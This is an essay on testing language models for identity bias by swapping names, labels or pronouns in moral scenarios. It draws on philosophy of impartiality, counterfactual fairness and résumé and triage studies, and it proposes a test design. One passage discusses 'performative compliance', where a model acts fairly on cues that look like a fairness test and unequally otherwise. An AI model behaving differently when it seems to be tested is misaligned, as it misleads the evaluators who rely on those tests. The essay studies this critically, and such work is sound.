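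Lemasters also discusses two critics of universalizability. Alasdair MacIntyre describes a pacifist who believes "I ought not to fight" but refuses to condemn others who do. The pacifist seems to make a moral judgment without extending it to similar people. This matters less for swap tests, in which one judge assesses two other people rather than deciding how to live. Don Locke's objection is more relevant. He argued that Hare's thesis amounts to saying that cases are alike unless they are different, which is trivial until someone says which differences count.

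### Impartiality

*Impartiality* is a stronger demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Bernard Gert's definition, on which a person is impartial in some respect, towards some group, if their actions in that respect are not influenced by which members of the group benefit or suffer. Impartiality is therefore always relative to a respect and a group. A score might be impartial between Canadians and Brazilians but not between men and women, so a tester has to report each comparison separately. Swap tests also require a small extension of the definition, because Gert mentions only the people who gain or lose by an action, and the tourist with the wallet is the one who acts.

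An abstract on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, distinguishes the impartial application of moral rules from impartial benevolence and from the impartial assessment of the rules themselves. A doorman who enforces a whites-only rule without exceptions applies it impartially, but the rule would fail an impartial assessment. Premise 1 requires at least impartial assessment of the rules, so that no acceptable rule gives weight to gender or race for its own sake. This is a substantive moral view, but people with very different moral theories share it, so it is a reasonable starting point for a test.

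### Counterfactual fairness

Computer scientists have given a related idea a mathematical form. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. To give "would have been" an exact meaning, they use a causal model with three parts:

- *U*, background factors that nobody observes and that no observed variable causes;
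- *V*, the observed variables, made up of the protected attribute *A* (such as race) and the remaining features *X*;
- *F*, a set of equations that compute each observed variable from its causes.

A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features *x* and attribute *a*, every possible prediction *y* and every alternative value *a′*,

*P*(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = *P*(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

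The arrow means that we overwrite the person's attribute. We infer *U* from what we know about the person, set *A* to *a′*, and then recompute everything that depends on *A*, including the prediction.

Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also tend to prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In an invented numerical version, a driver's preference for red cars is *X* = *U* + 2*A*, where *U* is aggressiveness and *A* is 1 for members of that race and 0 for others. A driver with *U* = 3 and *A* = 1 has *X* = 5. If the same driver had belonged to another race, *X* would have been 3.

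An insurer that bases its price on *X* alone doesn't use race, but it charges this driver as if their aggressiveness were 5 instead of 3, which is unfair by the definition. An insurer that uses *X* − 2*A* recovers the driver's real aggressiveness and charges for a 3 in both worlds, which is fair.

An ordinary text swap gives the opposite result for both insurers. It changes only the race label and leaves the driver's recorded taste for red cars at 5. The unfair insurer passes because it charges for a 5 both times, while the fair insurer fails because it charges for a 3 before the swap and a 5 after it.

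Definitions of counterfactual fairness differ in what they hold constant. Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what does not causally depend on the sensitive attribute. Later work often uses a looser version. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, describes counterfactual fairness as getting the same decision "provided all other attributes remain constant". Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, likewise require a model's output to stay the same when two inputs differ only in a sensitive attribute.

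Identity swaps are tests of this looser kind, which suits most moral scenarios because a goodness score should evaluate the act the text describes. The tourist kept the cash, and it doesn't matter whether a Brazilian upbringing would have made that more or less likely. The test becomes unreliable when the verdict depends on something that the text leaves out and that the reader has to infer from the person's identity.

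### When a swap should change the verdict

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, adapted counterfactual fairness to text. Let Φ(*x*) be the set of texts made by swapping identity terms in a text *x*. A classifier *f* is fair if

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)| ≤ ε for every *x′* in Φ(*x*)

where ε is a tolerance. With the goodness score in place of *f*, this is the "same score" condition with a margin. Garg and colleagues studied toxicity classifiers, and their baseline failed badly. It gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02.

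The researchers think some swapped pairs should be allowed different scores. On internet forums, "That's so gay" is usually an insult, while "That's so straight" is not. They call such pairs *asymmetric counterfactuals* and recommend leaving them out of Φ, since equal scores could harm the more vulnerable group. To see how much this matters, they trained a classifier to give swapped texts nearly equal scores and compared it with the baseline. The new classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the baseline had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these, about a third, had an asymmetric counterfactual, meaning that the identity term helped to make the comment toxic. None of the 20 cases where the new classifier did better had one.

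No automatic rule finds all the asymmetric pairs. Garg and colleagues mostly restricted their analysis to non-toxic comments, because a comment that is toxic only for attacking one vulnerable group becomes harmless under most swaps. They acknowledge that this misses some asymmetric pairs, as when a harmless mention of "black power" becomes "white power". The restriction would also work poorly for a goodness direction, because the tester needs bad acts as well as good ones to measure the gap. The tester has to look at the content of each scenario instead.

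Swaps fall into three classes, depending on whether widely held moral views imply that the verdict should change. In a *no change allowed* swap, both versions get the same verdict under all of those views. In a *change required* swap, they get different verdicts under all of them. In a *change allowed* swap, the views differ on whether the verdict should change. The table sorts some examples.

| Scenario | Swap | Class |
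|---|---|---|
| A tourist keeps the cash from a lost wallet | Canadian tourist to Brazilian tourist | No change allowed |
| A doctor prescribes a drug known to cause birth defects without asking about pregnancy | Woman of 30 to man of 30 | Change required |
| A teenager mocks a classmate's shoes with "That's so gay" | "gay" to "straight" | Change required |
| A passer-by shouts a slur at a stranger | One group and its slur to another group and its slur | Change allowed |
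| A club admits only white members | "white" to "Black" | Change allowed |
| A soldier kills an enemy in a war of aggression | Citizen of the invading country to citizen of the invaded one | Change allowed |
| A state rescues its own citizen before a foreigner in equal danger | Only the two victims trade nationalities | Change allowed |

The words "widely held" exclude the view of a racist, who might want a different verdict on the Brazilian tourist. Excluding that view is a moral choice, and premise 1 already depends on that choice.

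The doctor's case is easy because everyone agrees that the prescription might cause grave harm if the patient is pregnant. This makes it a useful directional test, like those in CheckList.

It is harder to say whether the judgment of a slur should stay the same when the targeted group is swapped. People who think the wrong lies in the intention to humiliate may judge a slur equally bad whichever group it targets. Those who emphasise its effects will say that a slur is worse when it recalls a history of persecution and makes its target fear violence. On this second view, the swap could change the judgment a lot or not at all, depending on the two groups.

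The two clubs divide people in a similar way. On one view, excluding anyone because of race is wrong, so both clubs are equally wrong. On another, racial exclusion is wrong because it keeps a subordinate group in its place, which a whites-only club can do and a club that excludes white people may not. Both principles are universal in Hare's sense. The same disagreement arises in legal disputes. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) cites an expert report from a lawsuit against Harvard University. The report estimated that an Asian-American applicant with a 25% chance of admission would have had more than a 36% chance if treated as white and more than a 95% chance if treated as African-American. People can accept those figures and still disagree about whether the policy wronged anyone.

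In the soldier's case, nationality matters only because it indicates which side the soldier is on. On one long-standing view, soldiers on both sides may kill enemy combatants as long as they follow the laws of war. Critics reply that people fighting for an aggressor have no right to kill those who resist. Proponents of either view would judge a citizen of the invading country who had joined the defenders as a defender.

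In all of these cases, something other than bare identity explains why the verdict might change, such as a possible pregnancy or the side a soldier fights on. The cases therefore don't refute premise 1, because it includes the words "merely as such". But this defence raises a version of Locke's triviality problem. If we can always attribute a difference in verdict to something other than mere identity, premise 1 is safe but has little content. The argument then depends on premise 2, and the tester has to show that the swap changed none of those other things.

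### Compatriots and special obligations

The rescue case deserves more attention because many people believe nationality matters morally. *Partialists* hold that we owe more to some people than to others because of our relationships with them. Cottingham's *Impartiality* (1998) explains that the Aristotelian tradition justifies partiality by appeal to virtuous dispositions, such as those involved in friendship. The Kantian tradition bases impartiality on fairness and equal respect, but tends to leave open how much partiality it permits.

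These arguments apply better to friends than to fellow citizens, most of whom will never meet. Partialists about nationality usually add that citizens support the same institutions by paying taxes and obeying the law, and depend on them for protection. On this view, a state that rescues a foreigner instead of its own citizen fails someone who had a special claim on it. Opponents answer that most people get their nationality by accident of birth, and that the foreigner is in just as much danger. Testers can't assume that the opponents are right, though they don't have to settle the dispute.

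Even under partialism, many nationality swaps should leave the verdict unchanged, because its principles apply to every state and imply that each owes more to its own citizens. If the French state rescues a French citizen first and the tester changes both the state and the citizen to Brazilian, partialists can judge the two versions alike, and so can their opponents. The verdict is in doubt only when the swap changes the relationship between the people involved. Preserving that relationship may take several coordinated edits. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022) extended automatic swaps to several words at once and to nationality terms.

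Partialism also does not justify bias in a judge who is outside the relationship. A special obligation binds only the people in the relationship. Canada's government may owe Canadians more than it owes Brazilians, but an onlooker from neither country has no such reason to judge a Canadian thief more leniently than a Brazilian one. A language model has no compatriots, so if its score favours Canadians in scenarios where nobody's relationships are relevant, partialists should object as much as anyone else.

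Sometimes it is unclear which relationship a swap should preserve. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, discusses the legal example of a man fired for being married to a man. If we change only the employee's sex, we get a woman married to a man, who would have kept her job, which suggests discrimination by sex. If we also change the spouse's sex, so that the marriage is still same-sex, we get a woman married to a woman, who would have lost her job too, which suggests discrimination by sexual orientation. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) notes that a counterfactual test requires first choosing which alternative worlds to consider.

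### Whether race can change on its own

Kohler-Hausmann, a professor of law and sociology at Yale, has a more basic objection. Many researchers define racial discrimination as the effect of changing someone's race while keeping everything else the same. She argues that race cannot be changed in this way.

Kohler-Hausmann's argument starts from the view, common among social scientists, that race is a social category and not a biological one. Slavery, colonisation and segregation created the racial categories of the United States, and those categories still affect where people live, which schools they attend and how others interpret what they do. On this view, it makes no sense to ask how a Black person's life would have gone if only their race had been different. She compares it to isolating the effect of being Germany instead of Uruguay, where nothing that could be the cause remains once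 we remove each country's history, institutions, culture and language.

The problem also arises in written cases, such as experiments in which researchers send employers identical résumés under names that suggest different races. Kohler-Hausmann points out that an employer who knows about segregated schooling may interpret the same high-school diploma differently for a Black and a white applicant, so identical résumés may not convey identical qualifications. Similarly, she argues that a man and a woman who apply for a job with the same résumé and in identical skirts differ in more than their sex, because the skirt means something different on each of them.

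Greiner and Rubin defend these experiments by proposing that the researcher changes the employer's perception of race, which a name can do instantly. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view in the literature on causal inference. Kohler-Hausmann answers that perceived race affects how employers interpret everything else about a candidate, so they do not first perceive a neutral candidate and then add a race. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) considers another approach, which separates the effects of race by causal path and keeps only those along "fair" paths, but someone still has to decide which paths are fair.

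Weinberger has the most convincing reply. A researcher who changes the name on a résumé changes a signal that normally tracks race, without changing anyone's race. Weinberger illustrates this with Kohler-Hausmann's imaginary society, in which Royals wear purple capes and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. If we lend a commoner a cape and people step aside, we have learned that royal status affects how people behave on pavements. We can learn this without knowing why Royals have this privilege or whether they should.

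This reply is even stronger for identity swaps in text. Garg and colleagues point out that they edit words, not people's identities. The tourist with the wallet exists only in a two-sentence scenario, so there is no childhood that would also have to change if the tourist's race did.

Kohler-Hausmann's point about interpretation still applies, though. Take the sentence "A security guard follows a Black customer around the shop." Replacing "Black" with "white" removes the suggestion of racial profiling, and so changes what the guard is doing. A model that scores the two versions differently may simply be responding to that change.

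Kohler-Hausmann accepts that résumé experiments can provide evidence of discrimination, but she argues that they persuade us because most people already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment, whatever their race. Identity swaps in a test of a language model likewise require prior agreement that the original and swapped cases deserve the same moral judgment.

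### Choosing scenarios

This suggests a rule for choosing test scenarios: *use a swap only if people with opposing moral views would judge both versions equally good, and none of them can name a morally relevant fact that the swap changes.*

The tester can list every reason someone might give for judging the versions differently. If people with a widely held view would accept one of the reasons, the tester drops or rewrites the scenario. A small change is often enough. For example, the doctor's case becomes usable if the drug is equally dangerous to everyone. It also helps to leave the other people in the scenario unidentified, as with the owner of the wallet, because a swap then can't turn a compatriot into a foreigner or an ordinary insult into a racial one.

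Testers should also check their own judgment against other people's. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, used a language model to rewrite online comments so that they no longer mentioned a particular group. Human raters then compared each rewritten comment with its original and answered, among other questions, whether both should get the same toxicity label. If most raters were unsure, the researchers treated the answer as a no. For moral scenarios, the tester could recruit raters who are known to disagree, such as partialists and their opponents, and keep a pair of scenarios only if a majority in each camp says both should get the same verdict, even if the raters disagree about how bad the act is.

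If the raters share a prejudice, they may reject the pairs that would have exposed it. The tester should ask raters for their reasons, and keep a pair if the only reason for rejecting it is the person's group.

A scenario can be suitable for testing one identity swap but not another. One in which a driver scratches a parked car and leaves without a note works for gender, race and nationality. If a man walks close behind a woman on an empty street at night, reversing their roles changes how threatening the situation is, so the scenario is not a good test for gender. The tester could still use it to compare two men's names.

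## What a swap changes besides identity

Premise 2, that a swap changes only who is involved, is doubtful because most words that identify a person carry other information too. Social scientists ran into this problem long before language models existed, when they began using names to study discrimination by employers.

### What a name carries

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to over 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They typically sent two stronger and two weaker résumés for each advertisement. In each pair, one résumé had an African-American-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other had a white-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. Résumés with white-sounding names received about one callback for every 10 sent, compared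 with about one for every 15 with African-American-sounding names. A white-sounding name increased callbacks as much as eight additional years of experience.

A stronger résumé also raised callbacks by nearly 30% for applicants with white-sounding names, but by less for those with Black-sounding names. Employers therefore made a smaller distinction between strong and weak candidates when the name sounded Black.

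Because the names were assigned at random, we can conclude that they caused the difference in callbacks, but not that race did. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that, technically, they measured the effect of a name's "racial soundingness". They used Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 to find names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked 30 people in Chicago about each name and dropped the few that didn't suggest the expected race. This showed that the remaining names suggest race, but they could also suggest other things.

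A name can signal social class as well as race. An employer might reject "Lakisha" because they associate the name with poverty. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relationship between a name's callbacks and the education of mothers who gave their babies that name. They also assigned applicants' addresses at random. A wealthier neighbourhood raised callbacks, but by no more for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones. If employers were worried about class, a good address should have helped Black-sounding names more. Both checks concern American employers, and a language model may have learned different associations from its training text.

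A name can also suggest a person's age. Someone with a name that was fashionable in the late 1970s is probably about fifty now, so replacing it with a recently popular one makes the person in the scenario seem decades younger. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) says a name can also reveal religion and nationality.

A study of 5,748 first names from US voter files found that the language model BERT was more likely to represent white and male names as a single token. These names appear more often in training text, and tokenizers tend to keep common words whole. Swapping a white-sounding name for a Black-sounding one therefore often changes the name's frequency and number of tokens as well.

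To separate these effects, An and Rudinger put 686 names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, where the name has no bearing on the right answer. For each name, they built a profile of how often the model chose wrong answers containing particular words. For example, with "Nichelle" in the question, BERT chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457. They then compared two groups of names at a time, checking whether each name's profile was closer to its own group's average than to the other's. If the groups made no difference, this would be true about half the time.

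BERT's profiles separated Black women's names from white women's names even when all were one token long. They also separated shorter from longer names within the same demographic group, so race and token count each had an effect with the other held constant. The results were weaker for RoBERTa and GPT-2, two other models of that generation. Fine-tuning BERT on questions with evenly distributed names hardly weakened these associations, which suggests that most of them came from its original training.

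Token count could affect a goodness score directly. Replacing a one-token name with a three-token name moves every later word two positions along, and if the researcher averages the hidden state over all tokens, the longer name has more weight in the average. Suppose each extra token lowers the score by 0.1, and names average 1.2 tokens in group A and 2.4 in group B. Replacing group A names with group B names would then shift the score by −0.12 on average, even if group membership itself had no effect.

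Testers can avoid this by choosing names with the same number of tokens, counted with the tested model's own tokenizer. "Nancy" is one token for BERT and two for GPT-2. However, one-token names are usually common ones, so matching on length may exclude the most distinctive names of a minority group. Testers can instead include names of all lengths, estimate the effect of an extra token by comparing names within the same group, and subtract that effect.

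### Grammar and related words

In English, a gender swap may change only one word. "The tired doctor lost his keys" becomes "The tired doctor lost her keys." In Spanish, "El médico cansado perdió sus llaves" becomes "La médica cansada perdió sus llaves." The article, noun and adjective all change, while "sus", which can mean "his" or "her", stays the same. Changing more words can move the hidden state further for reasons unrelated to gender, so a larger shift in Spanish doesn't show that the model is more biased in Spanish.

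Changing only some of the words that must agree with each other would leave a grammatical error, and the score might respond to that error. Sun (2026) had a similar problem in *From Language to Country to Valence* when auditing stereotypes in four languages. If a model completes "Ella es ..." ("She is ...") with *ingeniera*, the feminine form of "engineer", grammar alone may explain the choice. Sun therefore left both the subject and the occupation blank and offered *Él* with *ingeniero* or *Ella* with *ingeniera*, so that both options were grammatical. Swap testers should likewise change all the agreeing words together.

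The replacement word also has to match the original in everything except the identity being tested. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Beyond English*, built sentence pairs to test sentiment models in German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. They note that "boy" should become "girl". Changing it to "woman" would also change the person's age, "lady" would change the register, and "sister" would add a family relationship.

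Sometimes no edit changes just one thing. Fryer and colleagues give the example of an online comment about Muslim women and headscarves. Replacing only "Muslim" with "Jewish" would leave the headscarves in. Their language model also replaced the headscarves with yarmulkes, and because men traditionally wear yarmulkes, it changed the women to men. The resulting comment is consistent, but it differs from the original in gender as well as religion.

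### Separating a name from a gender

In *EQUITRIAGE*, a study of medical decisions from May 2026, Young and Matthews tried to separate the effect of a name from that of a stated gender. They built short case descriptions, or vignettes, from the records of a Boston hospital and added invented first names. Five language models then rated the vignettes on the scale emergency departments use for arriving patients, from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). For 9,346 vignettes, the researchers made a twin with the other gender and a new first name typical of the same racial group, keeping all the clinical details the same.

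The twins received different ratings in 9.9% of pairs for the most stable model, GPT-4.1-Nano, and in 43.8% for the least stable, Nemotron-3-Super. To see whether the differences ran consistently in one direction, Young and Matthews divided the number of pairs in which the woman received the less urgent rating by the number in which the man did. The ratio was 2.15 for DeepSeek-V3.1, 1.34 for Gemini-3-Flash, and between 0.92 and 1.11 for the other three. For chest pain, DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10.

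The researchers also tested parts of the swap separately with DeepSeek and Gemini. A gender-only swap changed "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "Keisha, 59-year-old male". A name-only swap replaced "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". Both are Black women's names, so this was a placebo swap. A third version removed the name and gender but kept the age. In the main experiment, a "blind" condition removed the name, age and gender from both twins.

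| Versions compared | Gemini: ratings changed | Gemini: ratio | DeepSeek: ratings changed | DeepSeek: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and twin with new name and gender | 11.7% | 1.34 | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| Original and gender-only swap | 19.2% | 1.00 | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| Original and name-only swap | 18.5% | 0.82 | 9.9% | 1.02 |
| Original and version with only age kept | 18.0% | 0.95 | 12.9% | 1.25 |
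| Two blind twins | 0.5% | 1.22 | 11.9% | 1.00 |

Young and Matthews conclude that a similar bias arises in different ways in DeepSeek and Gemini. The stated gender is enough to produce it in DeepSeek, but in Gemini it appears only when the name and gender change together.

For DeepSeek, the convincing evidence is the ratio of changes against the woman to changes against the man. Random changes should give a ratio of about 1, as they did for blind twins (1.00) and placebo swaps (1.02). The ratio rose to 1.57 when the stated gender changed and to 2.15 when the name changed with it. When both changed, roughly 770 changes went against the woman and 360 against the man, a net difference of about 4.4% of all pairs. For the gender-only swap, the net difference was about 2.4%. The share of changed ratings is uninformative because DeepSeek rated blind twins differently in 11.9% of pairs, even though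 their text should be the same, so most of its changes could be random variation between runs.

The same check weakens the paper's claim that all five models responded to gender more than chance would explain. Blind twins received different ratings more often than ordinary twins in Mistral-Small-3.2 (13.5% versus 12.7%) and in Nemotron (63.5% versus 43.8%).

Gemini's results are harder to interpret. The placebo swap changed 18.5% of its ratings, while rating the same vignettes twice changed only 0.4%. The names may not account for all of this gap, because the partial swaps ran on a different server from the main experiment. Each partial swap produced one new rating per vignette, so the ratings of the original vignettes apparently came from the main experiment. A difference between the servers could have added changes to every partial swap, which would explain why changing the name or the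 gender alone altered more ratings than changing both. The 0.4% figure doesn't rule this out, because both runs in that comparison used the second server. Young and Matthews suggest instead that ratings are more stable when the name and gender match.

They also attribute part of DeepSeek's bias to age, because the ratio was 1.25 when age remained and 1.00 when everything was removed. But the 1.25 comes from comparing an anonymous version with an original that still states the patient's gender, while the 1.00 comes from comparing two anonymous versions. The gender in the original could explain the 1.25 by itself.

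### Explicit labels

A tester could write "a Hispanic woman" or "a white man" instead of a name. Readers can infer little about class or age from these labels, but the labels draw attention to identity. Writers rarely mention a character's race unless it matters to the plot, so a label may make race seem relevant to what happened.

This problem is worse when only one group has a label. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues usually left the privileged group unmarked, because marking it sounds unnatural. One of their German pairs contrasts *ihm* ("him") with *dem Türken* ("the Turk"). The swap changes both which nationality the reader imagines and whether the sentence mentions nationality. Testers can separate these effects by comparing a version with no label, one with "German" and one with "Turkish". Going from no label to "German" shows the effect of mentioning a nationality, and going from "German"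 to "Turkish" shows the effect of which one it is.

Labels can also make a scenario look like a fairness test. Developers train models not to discriminate, and fairness tests commonly use phrases like "an African American patient". A model might learn to be careful around such phrases and still treat people unequally when their identity is less obvious. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) call this "performative compliance" and design an experiment to detect it.

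The study adapted 100 everyday dilemmas, each with two options and a description of one person involved. In one dilemma, a teacher has seen a friend and colleague bullying students and can report it or stay silent. Annotators marked which option was better for the described person, which in this dilemma was silence. A model first decided without any demographic information. It then received information about four people, A to D, who covered two genders and two racial or religious groups, and decided again assuming that each in turn was the described person.

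In the direct version, the prompt stated everyone's identity, as in "a: man, Asian". In the puzzled version, the model had to work out the same identities from clues such as "A is not a woman" and "Exactly 2 people are Asian", which together had only one solution. Across the dilemmas, Shafiei and colleagues used three genders (man, woman and non-binary) and five groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic, Muslim and white).

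The *against* rate is the share of dilemmas first decided in favour of the described person in which the model switched to the other option once it had information about identity. The *in-favour* rate is the share of dilemmas first decided against the person in which the model switched to favouring them. Going from labels to the hardest puzzles raised the against rate by 4.4 percentage points and the in-favour rate by 0.9. These averages cover 13 of the 14 models tested, because the other usually failed to give a valid answer.

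The in-favour rate minus the against rate fell by 10.6 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 4.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but rose by 4.0 for GPT-4o, 2.0 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.4 for Qwen3-235B.

Every group did worse on average when a puzzle replaced the label. The net figure fell by 3.2 points for men, 3.7 for women, 2.9 for white people, 3.3 for Black people and 5.0 for Hispanic people. Most of this drop comes from the change of cue, whichever group it describes. The differences between groups, which an identity swap measures, changed less. Black people were 0.9 points below white people with labels and 1.3 points below with puzzles. The difference between Hispanic and white people grew more, from 2.9 points to 5.0.

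### Does the puzzle change more than the cue?

A puzzle makes the prompt longer and requires the model to reason through a set of clues before deciding, and this extra work could affect the decision. Misidentification doesn't explain the results, since the 13 models correctly identified both gender and race in at least 91% of cases, and nearly all the failures were unreadable answers.

Shafiei and colleagues' argument that a general disturbance would have raised both rates equally isn't quite right, because the models' first decisions favoured the described person in only about a third of dilemmas. Suppose the puzzle made a model answer some of the questions afresh, with a 35% chance of favouring the person each time. Among those questions, 65% of the decisions that had favoured the person would change, and 35% of the others would. Enough fresh answers to raise the against rate by 4.4 points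 would raise the in-favour rate by about 2.4. The in-favour rate actually rose by 0.9 points, so a disturbance of this kind explains some of the asymmetry but not all of it.

In a control on six models, the researchers kept the structure of the puzzles but made them about people's favourite numbers and letters, and used first names to convey identity. This reproduced 85% or more of the original change in three small models, so the reasoning task caused most of the change in those models. It reproduced only 19% in DeepSeek-V3.2 and 33% in Gemini 3 Flash, and Grok 4.1 moved in the opposite direction. Shafiei and colleagues conclude that the missing label was the main cause for DeepSeek and Gemini.

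But the control, which uses names and an irrelevant puzzle, has no explicit labels either. Gemini's net figure was +11.4 with labels, −17.5 with names alone, and +10.4 in the control. If the missing label had caused the drop, the figure should have dropped in the control too, since it is hard to see why an irrelevant puzzle would restore the effect of a label.

DeepSeek doesn't fit the explanation well either. Its net figure fell by 0.7 points with easy puzzles but by 5.6 with hard ones, although the label was missing from both. The figure hardly changed with names and no puzzle.

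GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-20B treated the described person better when puzzles replaced labels, but worse when names did. Names lowered the net figure in 8 of the 13 models. A test that uses only one kind of cue may therefore give a result that another kind would reverse. The study gives good evidence that the form of a cue affects models' moral decisions, but much weaker evidence that models hide a prejudice whenever they encounter a label.

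### Agent, victim or beneficiary

In 64 of the 100 dilemmas, the described person has done something wrong. Reporting a bully, for example, counts as a decision against the described person, but it may well be the right decision. Shafiei and colleagues call the rise in the against rate a rise in harmful decisions, but part of it could come from models protecting wrongdoers less often.

The same ambiguity arises with a goodness score. Suppose a model is prejudiced against group B in two ways. It scores an act 0.4 lower when the agent belongs to B. It also gives less weight to what happens to members of B, so harming them scores 0.4 higher and helping them scores 0.4 lower. The table shows how the score shifts when a swap changes people from group A to group B.

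| Act | Swap the agent | Swap the victim or beneficiary | Swap both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the cash from someone's wallet | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Returning the wallet | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

A tester who replaced every name at once would find no shift for the theft, because the two prejudices cancel out. For the good act, the two add together, so the gap narrows by 0.8. Swapping one person's name at a time reveals both prejudices.

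Testing a group in both roles also helps to identify a group offset. If the score falls by 0.3 whether the member of group B is the thief or the victim, the model probably isn't judging thieves from B harshly, since prejudice against B would not make robbing its members seem worse. The words for B may have negative associations that lower any score.

In résumé and triage studies, the applicant or patient is always the person affected by the decision, so these studies don't measure how a model would judge the same people's actions.

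### A design for one scenario

The wallet scenario shows how to deal with these problems together. A test of gender can start from a version that doesn't mention it: "A passenger finds a wallet that another passenger left on a train and keeps the cash." In the good version, the passenger hands the wallet in. The tester then adds gender to one person at a time, using three kinds of cue.

| Cue | Example with the finder as a woman | Texts per role and version |
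|---|---|---|
| Name | "Laura finds a wallet ..." | 40 (20 names per gender) |
| Label | "A woman finds a wallet ..." | 4 (two wordings per gender) |
| Pronoun | "On her way home, a passenger finds a wallet ..." | 4 (two wordings per gender) |

With two roles (finder and owner) and two versions (good and bad), this gives 192 texts, plus the two without any gender. The names should have the same number of tokens in the tested model and be about equally common. They should come from the same decade and racial group, and from families with similar levels of education. Texts with a name or a label should contain no pronouns, so each text has only one cue.

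This set already contains the placebo swaps, such as one woman's name for another, or "a woman" for "a female passenger". To use all 40 names at once, we can divide them at random into two groups of 20, ignoring gender, and calculate the difference between the groups' average scores, repeating this a few thousand times. If the real difference between women's and men's names is larger than nearly all the random ones, the particular choice of names is unlikely to explain it.

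If names produce a shift and gender labels don't, either the names suggest something besides gender or the labels make the model more careful. Pronouns help decide between these explanations because they reveal gender without suggesting class or age and are too ordinary to look like a fairness test. If pronouns produce the same shift as names, gender is the likely cause. If they produce no shift, the names' other associations are a better explanation.

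The next step is to compare the two roles, separately for the good and bad versions, as in the table of shifts above. A final set of texts can name both people and include all four combinations of gender. This shows whether the score for a man who robs a woman differs from the score expected from the separate swaps.

No pronoun indicates race, so the third cue has to be an indirect hint. Bertrand and Mullainathan considered showing race through membership of a minority organisation but decided against it because they thought it might convey more than race. A hometown or a favourite food could do the same. The tester should therefore use several unrelated hints for each group and check whether they shift the score in the same direction.

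## How models' stated judgments change under swaps

Most identity-swap studies examine a model's answers rather than its hidden states. Their results are still relevant to a goodness direction because, if the direction follows the model's own evaluation of an act, a swap that changes the model's verdict should usually change the score too. Answers lean fairly consistently one way for gender, but the size of the effect for nationality and race depends heavily on how researchers word the question.

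### Harming a woman and harming a man

Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten models from nine companies whether it is acceptable to harm one person to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The harm was abuse or torture, and the victim was a woman or a man, which made four questions. They asked each model each question 50 times, in a new chat every time, and the model had to reply with a single number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table gives the average answers.

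| Model | Abuse, woman | Abuse, man | Torture, woman | Torture, man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 6.20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.32 | 7.00 | 6.94 | 6.98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.87 | 7.00 | 6.74 | 7.00 |
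| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.08 | 6.88 |

No model rated violence against a woman as more acceptable, on average, than the same violence against a man. Three models gave the same answer to every question, and the other seven showed a statistically significant difference for at least one kind of violence. The average difference was 2.13 points for abuse and 0.78 for torture. The difference varied a lot between models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6 accounting for more than three-quarters of the total for abuse.

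Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully approved of torturing a woman but almost entirely rejected abusing one. Bolzoni and Capraro had included torture for comparison, because abuse is central to public debate about violence against women and torture is not. They think this explains why the difference was larger for abuse. Alternatively, the swap may have changed the act, since "abuse a woman" may suggest domestic or sexual violence, while "abuse a man" may suggest a beating or insults. That would violate premise 2, which requires a swap to change only who is involved. However, this explanation fits GPT-5.5 poorly, because its difference was nearly as large for torture (4.22 points) as for abuse (5.06).

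All 50 repetitions used the same wording, so the results are less general than they look. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference for abuse was 35 times its standard error, so we can be sure that the model answers these two sentences differently. But we can't tell from this experiment what would happen with a different catastrophe or a different description of the violence, and Bolzoni and Capraro acknowledge that they tested only one framing and one language.

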